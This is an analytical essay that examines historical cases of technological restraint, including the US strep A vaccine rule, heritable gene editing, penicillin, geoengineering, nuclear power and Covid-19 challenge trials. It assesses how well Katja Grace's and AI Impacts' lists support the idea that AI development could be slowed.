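In 1972 the FDA took over responsibility for vaccines from the National Institutes of Health and began reviewing products already on the market. One of its expert panels examined bacterial mixtures that had no defined standard of strength. Manufacturers sold them for conditions including colds, asthma and arthritis, without evidence from controlled studies that they were safe or effective. The panel concluded that strep A material in such mixtures posed an unacceptable risk. The FDA put this conclusion into a regulation, 21 CFR 610.19, published on 5 January 1979.

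The FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), which withdrew the regulation, says the rule was only ever meant for those old mixtures. The agency had a reason to play down its own rule, but the panel's 1977 findings support this account. The panel said it was not condemning purified strep A antigens (the parts of the bacterium that provoke an immune response), which researchers were then testing in people under controlled conditions.

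The regulation's wording was much broader than its purpose. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* (Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues, 2023) quotes the rule as barring "Group A streptococcus organisms or their derivatives" from vaccines. Developers thought it applied to new vaccines too, and said so at public meetings, including a workshop in Maryland in March 2004. The FDA announced on 2 December 2005 that it would withdraw the rule, effective 2 June 2006, and called it obsolete and a "perceived impediment" to new vaccines.

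Before then, the FDA had allowed at least one trial, which tested a vaccine in 29 healthy adults. Reuters Health's *Recombinant Multivalent Group A Strep Vaccine Shows Promise In Phase I Trial* reported the results in August 2004, sixteen months before the agency announced the withdrawal. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) lists the FDA as the trial's regulator but places the trial after the ban ended. Karen Kotloff, who led the trial, told Reuters Health that the last strep vaccine to enter a clinical trial had done so about thirty years earlier. If her estimate is right, new trials had stopped some years before the FDA issued the rule.

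The case therefore looks like Maas's example of English sawmills, which investors avoided because they feared a law that did not exist. Here the law existed, but developers believed it covered more than the FDA had intended. Walkinshaw and colleagues call the effect on later vaccines an "unintentional consequence". On that reading, nobody decided to hold back modern strep A vaccines, and their delay began with a decision about older, much cruder products.

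A safety concern prompted the rule. Between 1965 and 1967, Massell and colleagues in Boston gave a partly purified strep A vaccine to 21 healthy children, all siblings of rheumatic fever patients. The children received weekly injections of increasing doses for 18 to 33 weeks, according to Asturias and colleagues. Two of the children developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did. The Boston team compared these three cases among 18 strep throat infections (17 per cent) with five cases among 447 infections (about 1 per cent) in earlier, unvaccinated siblings of patients.

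The difference is alarming, but the study had no control group and reported nothing about the 85 other healthy siblings from whom the team had picked the 21. *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a paper on the World Health Organization's plan for developing a vaccine, adds that all three children had caught strep A before they fell ill, so the infection could have caused the rheumatic fever. Other evidence from the period was encouraging, and giving up on vaccines at that point did harm. According to Walkinshaw and colleagues, researchers in the 1970s vaccinated volunteers and then deliberately exposed them to the bacterium, and the best result was 89 per cent protection with no serious side effects.

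It is less clear that the rule explains why there is still no vaccine. Walkinshaw and colleagues believe its effects lasted at least a decade after its withdrawal. That is plausible, since a field that goes without trials for 25 years loses funding and researchers. But the rule was American, and developers elsewhere did not produce a vaccine either. The five modern trials that Asturias and colleagues reviewed enrolled fewer than 200 people in total and found no serious safety problems, yet none led to a large trial of whether a vaccine prevents disease. In June 2026, twenty years after the rule lapsed, the American company Vaxcyte announced that it had given its candidate vaccine to a first volunteer (Vaxcyte, 2026). It plans to enrol about 80 adults and expects results in the second half of 2027.

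The biology is difficult. The main target for vaccines, a surface molecule called the M protein, has more than 200 variants, and the common ones differ between regions. The most advanced candidate as of 2023 combined pieces from 30 variants. It would cover 75 per cent of strains in North America but only 28 per cent in East Africa, by one genetic estimate. Its developers expect wider protection because antibodies against one strain can also work against others. Researchers also lack a validated blood test for whether a vaccinated person is protected, so they need large, expensive trials to find out.

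Money is another obstacle. The disease does most of its damage in poorer countries, and *The "Cairo Accord"* (2026), a review of efforts to eradicate rheumatic heart disease, lists the lack of substantial financial incentives for manufacturers among the reasons for slow progress. Manufacturers, like regulators, therefore capture little of the value. Grace's criterion refers only to "economic value" and does not account for who captures it.

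*The Slr protein of Streptococcus pyogenes is selectively expressed in vivo* traces Grace's figure of 500,000 deaths a year to an estimate published in 2005, so the figure describes the end of the period and may not hold for each year since the 1970s. Asturias and colleagues use a higher estimate of 639,000. The delay would account for fewer deaths than either estimate of the disease's toll, because an earlier vaccine would have protected against only some strains and reached only some of the people at risk.

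### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Grace uses the genetic manipulation of people as her example of rivals holding back without an agreement. She groups it with human cloning, but the two have different histories.

Cloning became a practical possibility in February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries did the same. Nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists. Clonaid, a company connected to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

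Safety was clearly one reason for the bans. The Scottish team had needed 277 reconstructed eggs to produce one lamb, and that many failures, some late in pregnancy, would be ethically unacceptable with human mothers. But the same inefficiency made cloning a poor product, and there was already little demand for it. The bans therefore show that countries can agree to forbid a technology, but they are only weak evidence that anyone will give up a technology they want.

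Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person can pass the change on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. In December 2019, after a third edited child had been born, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

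He Jiankui's experiment shows that a small team could do heritable editing, so a sceptic can't say it was impossible. It also shows the limits of the restraint, because Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003 and didn't stop him. The government then tightened its rules, and since March 2021 Chinese criminal law has specifically covered implanting edited or cloned human embryos. A state that saw the technology mainly as a way to overtake its rivals would have been more likely to support his work.

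Since December 2015, the US Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's budget that stops the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Grace is right that the United States and China have no agreement on the subject, but some other countries do. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention, which roughly thirty states have joined, prohibits changes meant to alter the genes of a person's descendants, and a 1998 protocol prohibits human cloning. Britain and Germany have not joined the convention, but both restrict heritable editing under their own laws.

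Commercial interest returned in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Its investors include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced a similar aim that year. Both presented their work as research that would have to establish safety first. Even so, wealthy investors were openly funding a technology that He Jiankui had been imprisoned for using six years earlier, which suggests that the restraint had depended partly on nobody wanting to be associated with him.

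The embryo editing that countries have passed up would help relatively few families, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. The competitive advantage that Grace has in mind would have to come from improving traits such as intelligence, which depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Nobody can yet make that many changes safely, and a government that tried would also wait about twenty years for the children to grow up. American companies already sell the nearest practical substitute, tests that rank embryos by predicted risk of disease and in some cases by predicted intelligence, and have met little resistance.

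Heritable editing is still one of the stronger entries. It was feasible in a simple form, people held it back mainly for safety and ethical reasons, and rival powers did so separately. It remains uncertain whether they would keep holding it back if it offered the advantage Grace describes.

### Penicillin

Grace's list includes penicillin, which was neglected for eleven years after Fleming's observation in 1928. She writes that many people had noticed moulds or plants stopping bacterial growth over the thousands of years before that, but had made so little use of it that Fleming's observation still counted as a discovery. Her source for the period after 1928 is a private conversation with Rick Korzekwa, her colleague at AI Impacts.

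Some people did work on penicillin before 1939. Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, successfully treated eye infections with a crude extract in 1930. Soon afterwards, Harold Raistrick's team in London tried to purify penicillin but gave up because it was so unstable. Technical difficulty explains part of the delay, but these efforts were small given how many people were dying of infections.

Events after 1939 support Grace's case in one respect. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's group in Oxford used penicillin to cure infected mice in May 1940 and treated their first patient in February 1941. By 1944 manufacturers could supply large numbers of Allied soldiers. Researchers and manufacturers overcame the obstacles quickly once they worked on them, so the obstacles could probably have been overcome earlier.

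But the speed of those last years also counts against her conclusion that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Before the mouse experiment, nobody had shown that penicillin could cure an infection inside the body. Once the Oxford group had shown it, governments and drug companies spent heavily to produce it, and the war added urgency. Penicillin is good evidence that people can overlook a valuable technology for years, but it provides little evidence about whether they can refrain from developing one once everyone knows its value.

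### How much rests on Grace's guesses

Grace guesses that the technologies on her list have substantial value, and says only that their progress "appears" slower than it could be. In a footnote, she credits Maas's spreadsheet, *Paths Untaken* and GPT-3, an early language model, with some of the inspiration. Her list is therefore partly a selection from his, so the overlap between them adds no independent support for an entry.

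Grace doesn't estimate the economic value of any entry, and strep A is the only one for which she gives a number. The omission hardly matters for nuclear power or genetically modified crops, because large industries in some countries show what the others gave up. But geoengineering, gene drives and human genetic enhancement have no such industries, so readers have only her judgment that these technologies would be worth having.

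It is even harder to estimate how fast a technology could have progressed. Grace includes Covid-19 vaccines because many people died while the vaccines went through the usual trials. Yet regulators authorised the first ones in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, while most earlier vaccines had taken many years. They were slow only compared with a world in which companies sold them as soon as they could make them. Grace has that comparison in mind, and by that standard almost any safety testing of a useful product would qualify for the list.

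Her guesses matter more later in the essay, when she draws on the list. Some people worried about AI assume that huge efforts would delay it by only a couple of years, and Grace replies that regulation or public distaste often slows things by much more. Strep A is the only entry that gives a duration, and the rule did stand for 27 years, but the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research resumed it in less than a year. She also infers from the list that countries with quite different cultures tend to adopt similar forms of caution. Human cloning and heritable editing support this, while fracking and genetically modified food, which the United States embraced and much of Europe rejected, are evidence against it.

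## How AI Impacts defined and collected "resisted technological temptations"

Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts tried to go beyond guesses like hers by studying individual technologies in depth. In the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, they looked for technologies that somebody had passed up for the sake of others, and tried to establish how much value was given up and why. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, was the main author of all three of the project's published case studies.

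AI Impacts' definition is narrower than Grace's criterion in two ways. The actor must be one who "might have expected to capture substantial value" from the technology, and the feared harm must not fall directly on that actor.

### Who is tempted

The same technology can tempt one actor and not another, because the value must go to a particular actor. In AI Impacts' geoengineering case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger assessed the incentive separately for global organizations, large countries, coastal cities and oil companies. Some coastal cities could lose more to flooding than geoengineering would cost, but levees would protect a city for a similar price or less, so a city that ignores geoengineering gives up very little. Heninger thought large countries were most likely to act, since they could pay for it themselves and would gain around $10 billion a year. In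 the companion study of nuclear power, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), he treated Italy as having resisted the temptation and France as having given in.

AI Impacts departed from this part of the definition when it reported the sums at stake. It listed the value resisted for geoengineering as $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, which is the benefit to the whole world. A large country's gain would be about one per cent of the lower figure. Korzekwa acknowledged that the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and considered this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance.

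The phrase "might have expected" refers to what the actor could have believed at the time, so a technology that later proved disappointing can still qualify. The compilers also don't have to show that anyone actually expected to profit. AI Impacts sets no minimum for "substantial".

The actor also doesn't have to hold out completely. The list includes human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease, even though researchers have run such trials for dozens of diseases. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) acknowledges that ethical concerns have slowed the trials but not stopped them. Maas, who counts only technologies withheld indefinitely, would have to leave them out.

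### Why the harm must fall on someone else

The last part of the definition excludes technologies that an actor dropped because they failed, cost too much or endangered the actor. It would exclude the nuclear-powered aircraft, given Kennedy's stated reasons for cancelling it. It would also exclude an AI system that a company stopped working on because it expected the system to kill its staff.

The exclusion fits AI Impacts' focus on "uninternalized downsides", harms that the decision-maker does not count as a personal loss. Its examples are ethical concerns, risks to people with no recourse, and risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. Many people who want to slow AI fear that it will kill everyone, developers included, and that risk could belong in the last group if the developers don't believe in it.

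Disbelief in the risk matters most for AI. A developer who is convinced that a system will be fatal has a selfish reason to stop, as Grace argued, and nobody needs historical precedents to see why. A developer who expects a large profit and thinks the danger is imaginary is much harder to stop. Other people would have to intervene, for instance by passing a law or refusing funding, and past cases might show when that works.

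AI Impacts words this condition differently in two places. Its description of the project refers to downsides that would not "directly" affect the actor, while its list refers to downsides "not imminently accruing to the decision-maker". A developer who holds back from fear of a disaster thirty years away that would kill the developer too would meet only the second version.

Nuclear power fits neither version very well. The list gives the actors as "some countries", but an accident would hurt many of the same people who had given up the electricity. Italians who voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, could reasonably have feared for themselves. The case fits better if the tempted actor is a power company and its opponents live near the proposed plant. But the value given up would then be the company's profit, which is not what AI Impacts estimated. Geoengineering has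 the same problem, because it might disrupt rainfall in the country that carried it out.

The definition also doesn't specify whose concerns count. Drug companies had good reason to want faster trials during the Covid-19 pandemic, but institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, could slow or block them. Heninger counts this as partly resisting the temptation. That fits the project's question, which is about any force that can overcome an incentive, but an entry on the list may therefore show no self-restraint by the actor who was tempted.

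Motives are hard to establish even in a well-documented case. American safety rules made new nuclear plants far more expensive from the late 1960s, and Heninger was unsure why. The regulator may have had little incentive to see plants built, or activists may have driven up costs on purpose. He wrote that deciding between these explanations would mean investigating the motives of individual officials in the 1960s and 1970s, which he did not attempt. Because the definition depends on motive, the American part of the nuclear case is only provisionally a resisted temptation.

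### The method and the missing guide

AI Impacts said its researchers would look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. They would then choose a promising case and answer the questions in a document called the Resisted Technological Temptation Guide.

AI Impacts marked the guide "Forthcoming", and the label was still there after the last edit to the project's description, on 12 October 2023, more than six months after the case studies came out. Perhaps as a result, the three studies are organised quite differently. Heninger went through geoengineering actor by actor and nuclear power country by country. His study of challenge trials is mostly a history of the practice and an estimate of how much sooner Covid-19 vaccines could have arrived. A published set of questions would have made the cases easier to compare and let outsiders investigate other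 cases in the same way.

The researchers searched only for cases of restraint, though answering the project's question also requires cases in which people had the same concerns and went ahead anyway. In the nuclear study, Heninger partly fills this gap by noting that France also had significant anti-nuclear protests, with much less success. But the list has no heading for temptations that people gave in to.

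### What the list contains

For each of the three investigated cases, the list gives the main actors, the value resisted, the period and a short explanation. It then lists eleven "plausible cases" that AI Impacts had not investigated. Six of these closely match items on Grace's list.

| Plausible case | Actors or dates given by AI Impacts | On Grace's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer | Many actors, 1985 to the present | No |
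| Nanotechnology | Scientists and governments, over five decades | No |
| Airships | None | No |
| Genetic engineering of humans | None | Yes |
| Studies prevented by ethics boards or European data rules | None | Yes |
| Recreational drug development | None | Yes |
| Dietary restrictions | Most or all human cultures | No |
| Genetically modified organisms | Some countries | Yes |
| Nuclear explosions in construction | None | No |
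| Fracking | Some countries | Yes |
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, land mines and others | Some countries, at some times | Yes, except land mines |

Grace also mentions geoengineering, nuclear energy and the slow testing of Covid-19 vaccines, so nine of the fourteen entries overlap with hers. Because she works at AI Impacts, this overlap is weak evidence that the entries are sound.

Heninger had posted an earlier version on an internet forum in December 2022, saying that AI Impacts hoped to publish its investigations soon. That version had fifteen entries, the later fourteen plus atomic gardening, in which breeders expose plants to radiation in the hope of useful mutations. AI Impacts gave no reason for dropping atomic gardening, but it would have been a weak example, since breeders have produced thousands of crop varieties with radiation. In the ten months between the two versions,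 the researchers studied three of the existing temptations and added none.

The later version adds a heading, "other notable failures of selfish expected value maximization", for cases in which somebody apparently neglected a profitable technology for reasons other than concern about harm to others. AI Impacts lists three, again without investigating them: the AI winters, the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War, and Project Excalibur, an American plan to shoot down missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions.

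The wartime delay fits the heading best, because a government pursuing only its own advantage would probably have moved faster. In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, but the United States did not commit to a large programme until nearly two years later.

Excalibur is a more doubtful case. Maas puts it among projects the United States gave up because of risk and treaty commitments, while AI Impacts lists it among cases without such motives. Both classifications may be wrong. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories disputed the early test results, and if the laser was never going to work, the government served its own interests by dropping it. The AI winters raise a similar question, because funders cut their spending after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised.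 In hindsight the funders missed something very valuable, but the computers of the time may have been too weak for the money to achieve much.

### Technologies whose progress stopped for any reason

AI Impacts keeps a separate collection that does not consider motives, *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), also mainly by Heninger. It covers eleven measures of performance, such as the fuel efficiency of farm tractors and the length of the longest bridge. Heninger took the figures from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* and from AI Impacts' earlier research on sudden jumps in progress. He looked for flat stretches by eye, without statistical analysis.

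He counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. By 1976, lasers had made the brightest artificial light about ten billion times more intense, but the record then barely moved for 19 years. The 1970 altitude record for a crewed flight still stood when he published the collection in 2023. The figures are rough, because two of the 18 plateaus are periods when particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly, and at least three lasted to the end of the data, so their full length is unknown.

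Heninger suggests several general explanations for the plateaus. A technology may reach a physical limit, or engineers may perfect one basic design and make no further progress until somebody finds another. Cheaper fuel gives manufacturers less reason to build efficient tractors. Several plateaus coincide with the Second World War, when governments moved researchers to other work. He also lists regulation, but doesn't attribute any particular plateau to it.

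AI Impacts groups this collection of plateaus with its work on when advanced AI might arrive, and the temptations project with its work on how people might respond to AI. The plateaus are relevant to whether a forecaster should expect a trend to continue by default, but they don't show that anyone could stop a trend on purpose.

The collection has an advantage over a list of resisted temptations because a technology did not have to stall to be included. Ten of the eleven measures stopped improving at least once, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often progress stops, because a search for sudden jumps is likely to find technologies with flat periods between the jumps. A technology can also improve while the measure stays flat. For example, tractors can become more powerful or easier to use without burning less fuel for the same work.

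### After October 2023

The project's published work dates almost entirely from 2023. AI Impacts released the three case studies on 30 March and Korzekwa's summary on 11 April, and Heninger revised the study of challenge trials in June. On 19 October, Korzekwa and Heninger (2023) published *Examples of Regulated Things*, which they labelled an early draft. It began a different list, meant to help people design rules for AI hardware. That month Heninger also referred to his case studies in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, where he described resisted temptations as technologies under a "long term pause". This description is looser than the project's own because it leaves out both the tempted actor and the harm to others.

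Heninger last edited the list of temptations on 23 October 2023, according to a copy from April 2026, and AI Impacts appears to have added nothing since. Its 2026 *Sitemap* shows only five pages for the project: the list, the project description and the three case studies. *Recent Changes*, a log that covers August 2024 to October 2026, shows no edits to any of them. Grace and her colleagues kept updating other parts of the site, including a page about their 2023 survey of AI researchers, which she edited in July 2025. The eleven plausible cases are therefore still candidates, and anyone who cites the list as fourteen examples of resistance is relying mostly on entries without a published AI Impacts case study.

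## The three cases AI Impacts investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials

The three case studies give numerical estimates of what people gave up, which Maas and Grace had mostly left to the reader's judgment. The estimates are rough, with the high ends ten times the low ends. They also differ between AI Impacts' list of temptations and Korzekwa's summary of Heninger's research.

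| Case | Value given up, according to the list | Value given up, according to Korzekwa |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | The same in one passage, "hundreds of billions or trillions" a year in another |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Sometimes tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year |
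| Vaccine challenge trials for Covid-19 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1,000,000 lives | Billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives |

### Geoengineering

Heninger studied one kind of geoengineering, stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for more than a year. AI Impacts estimates the direct cost of aerosol injection at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

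To estimate the benefit, Heninger put the damage from climate change at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and assumed that geoengineering would prevent most of it. He put the indirect costs at perhaps $100 billion a year or less, because dimmer sunlight would reduce solar power and might slow crop growth.

Most of this value lies in the future. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, since it would work within months or years and warming does not yet cost very much. A government could wait until the 2040s and still get most of the mid-century benefit. So far people have held back research, whose only value is to improve the chance of having a safe method ready when someone wants it. AI Impacts did not estimate the value of that research.

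The figure also assumes that the method would work. AI Impacts considers its risks much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but outdoor experiments are one way to test this. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reported that more than 40 experts had warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. For example, they thought reflective particles could heat the stratosphere and disturb winds enough to warm northern Eurasia in winter. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal opposes even research, partly on the grounds that climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies. If that continued, there would be much less damage to prevent than the figure assumes.

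The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed the idea in 1974, but for three decades climate scientists treated it as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with an essay in 2006. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. They still did very little research outdoors. According to AI Impacts, this was because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so government funders rarely paid for it, and because environmental groups campaigned against the few experiments that researchers proposed.

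Heninger counted two attempts at outdoor experiments since 2010, both unsuccessful. The best-known attempts fit his explanation to different degrees. In Britain, the SPICE team planned to spray a little water from a one-kilometre hose attached to a tethered balloon. The project's funder postponed the launch in September 2011 because the team had not consulted the public enough, and the team gave up the test in 2012. Campaigners had opposed it, but the researchers were also troubled that people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology. Harvard's SCoPEx project followed the process Heninger describes almost exactly. The team planned to test its equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and environmental groups objected, and the project's own advisory committee then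 recommended against the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Heninger also argues that the lack of experiments is the main reason no country has deployed geoengineering. Opponents often also argue that it would tempt countries to stop cutting emissions and that no institutions exist to govern it. Heninger doubts that these arguments explain much, because countries already cut emissions less than a rational actor would, and large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear. He may be right, but no large country has tried to deploy geoengineering and failed for lack of data, so nobody knows whether good experimental results would change a government's mind.

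Others have attempted geoengineering since. The American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes how the city council of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment in 2024 that sprayed sea salt into the air from the deck of an old aircraft carrier. The experiment was about brightening clouds over the sea, a different method from the one AI Impacts studied. Tennessee banned geoengineering the same year, and Florida followed in 2025. Some supporters of these state bans believed that aircraft were already secretly spraying chemicals, which is a different motive from the caution AI Impacts had in mind. The European Union has taken a precautionary position on reflecting sunlight, according to the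 Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Research funding has nevertheless grown. In May 2025 the British government's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. That October, Stardust, a company that hopes to sell a complete system to governments, raised $60 million. By the end of 2025 research was less restrained than when AI Impacts described it, although no country had deployed the technology.

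### Nuclear power

Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. France adopted it after the 1973 oil crisis, under a plan the government announced without public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Italy and later Germany closed their plants, while the United States kept its own but almost stopped building more. AI Impacts dates the start of this restraint to 2011 in Germany, 1987 in Italy and 1964 in the United States, when protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California.

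Heninger's most detailed calculation is for the United States. Americans use about four billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. He supposed that nuclear power could take over another 20 per cent of this from coal, and that under better regulation it would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour:

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year.

He then added the harm from burning fuel. Using published estimates of deaths and emissions per unit of electricity, he found that replacing that much coal would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year and $30 billion of climate damage. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage, with almost no direct saving.

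The American total therefore comes to about $46 billion a year for coal and $20 billion for gas. Both figures are above the range on AI Impacts' list, and Korzekwa's "tens of billions" reflects the case study better. The list's range fits the European countries. Heninger estimated Italy's loss at €1.8 billion a year, based on a 2008 claim by Italy's pro-nuclear government that abandoning nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion. Spread over the 21 years since the 1987 referendum, that sum would be about €2.4 billion a year, and the government had an obvious reason to choose a high figure.

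The coal figures look too high for the United States. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Those reactors supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, and Heninger estimated 20,000 for the same share. Coal's share of American electricity has also fallen below 20 per cent, so much of any new nuclear power would now replace gas.

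#### How far regulation raised American costs

The $16 billion figure depends on what nuclear power would have cost under different rules. One of Heninger's two sources claimed that it could cost $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. For the other, he started from an American cost of $150 and took construction to be 80 per cent of that, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, which would reduce the $120 to $30 and the total to $60. This assumes that regulators could remove the whole difference between American and Korean construction costs.

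Korzekwa writes that safety oversight increased American construction costs "by a factor of ten". The case study reports a similar increase, with reactors begun in the late 1970s costing nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. It also attributes the increase to safety rules, especially changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made while plants were being built.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to separate the causes. They divided the cost of a standard American plant design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72 per cent of the increase. They also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, up to 2017. About 30 per cent of its cost increase came from safety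 measures that directly interfered with construction, such as inspections and quality control. About another 30 per cent came from design changes, and most of the rest came from workers becoming less productive for reasons other than regulation. In a survey from the period, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27 per cent of their unproductive time.

Regulation probably contributed more to rising costs than the 30 per cent suggests. Engineers often redesigned plants with safety in mind, and according to a government database that the team used, part of the rise in indirect costs came from new rules and builders' reactions to them. The containment building was also only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and the data begin in 1976, after much of the increase that AI Impacts describes. The study therefore can't show how much of the ninefold rise regulators caused, but it makes it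 hard to believe they caused all of it.

If better rules had closed only 30 per cent of the construction-cost gap with South Korea, American construction would cost $93 per megawatt-hour instead of $120, and the total cost would be $123. That is well within the $70 to $160 range that the same source gives for coal, and far above its $40 to $70 range for gas. The direct saving might then disappear, leaving only the benefits to health and the climate.

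#### Accidents and the industries that used them

In Italy, voters rather than costs stopped nuclear power. In a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, between 70 and 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on three technical questions. The government closed the last plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Italy the most direct case of Chernobyl's effect on public approval of nuclear power, which in many places has never recovered.

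An accident may not be enough by itself to hold back a technology. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that growth in the number of reactors dropped after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies increased their political donations, and members of Congress who received them became more likely to vote against nuclear power. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more anti-nuclear speeches, but not more speeches about other public safety issues. Some of the opposition therefore came from competitors exploiting a fear they had not created, and was closer to the dairy industry's campaign against margarine than to concern for others.

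Chernobyl also came too late to explain why Americans stopped beginning work on new plants. According to AI Impacts, no US reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 has come into service, and 1978 was a year before even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that Americans lost 141 million years of life after Chernobyl, or about 3.7 million a year, because of air pollution from fossil-fuel plants used instead of nuclear ones. Heninger's figure of 20,000 deaths a year would equal 200,000 years of life lost annually, assuming each victim lost ten years. The first estimate is nearly twenty times the second, and Makarin and colleagues warn that their worldwide total should not be taken literally.

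The harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out is better documented. The government decided on the phase-out after Fukushima, when the country's anti-nuclear movement was already decades old. Using research by Jarvis and two colleagues, Heninger reported that closing half the reactors had added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. In a working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) had valued the total harm at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from the deaths. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but still concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of an accident significantly to think the phase-out worthwhile.

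#### Reversals since 2023

Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 and has begun to dismantle its plants. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, a majority voted to restart it, but there were too few votes for the result to be valid.

Other governments have moved back toward nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. The Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants that August, and in October the Italian cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again. In January 2026 the company that owns the ruined Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan, its first restart since the accident. President Donald Trump signed orders in May 2025 to simplify American licensing, which can take almost a decade, according to Heatmap. Only three American reactors have entered service this century, so it will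 take years to find out whether easier licensing is enough. A country can evidently reconsider after avoiding nuclear power for nearly forty years, but it will have few people who know how to build a plant.

### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose participants to the disease instead of waiting, so the trial needs far fewer people and can finish in about two months. AI Impacts argues that such trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use sooner.

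Heninger estimated that a challenge trial starting in July 2020, when the large Pfizer and Moderna trials began, would have saved two of the four months those trials took. He also considered a more extreme plan, in which researchers would have skipped the preparations in March 2020 and exposed volunteers directly to people ill with Covid-19. That might have saved six months, though he called the figure very speculative.

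He used estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the pandemic had cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and killed 1.1 to 1.4 million people there by April 2022. He spread these losses evenly over 25 months, so two months would account for $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. To estimate worldwide losses, he multiplied the money by four and the deaths by six.

| | Vaccines two months sooner | Vaccines six months sooner |
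|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided, United States | $0.8–1.8 trillion | $2.4–5.3 trillion |
| Deaths avoided, United States | 90,000–110,000 | 260,000–340,000 |
| Cost avoided, world | $3.2–7 trillion | $10–21 trillion |
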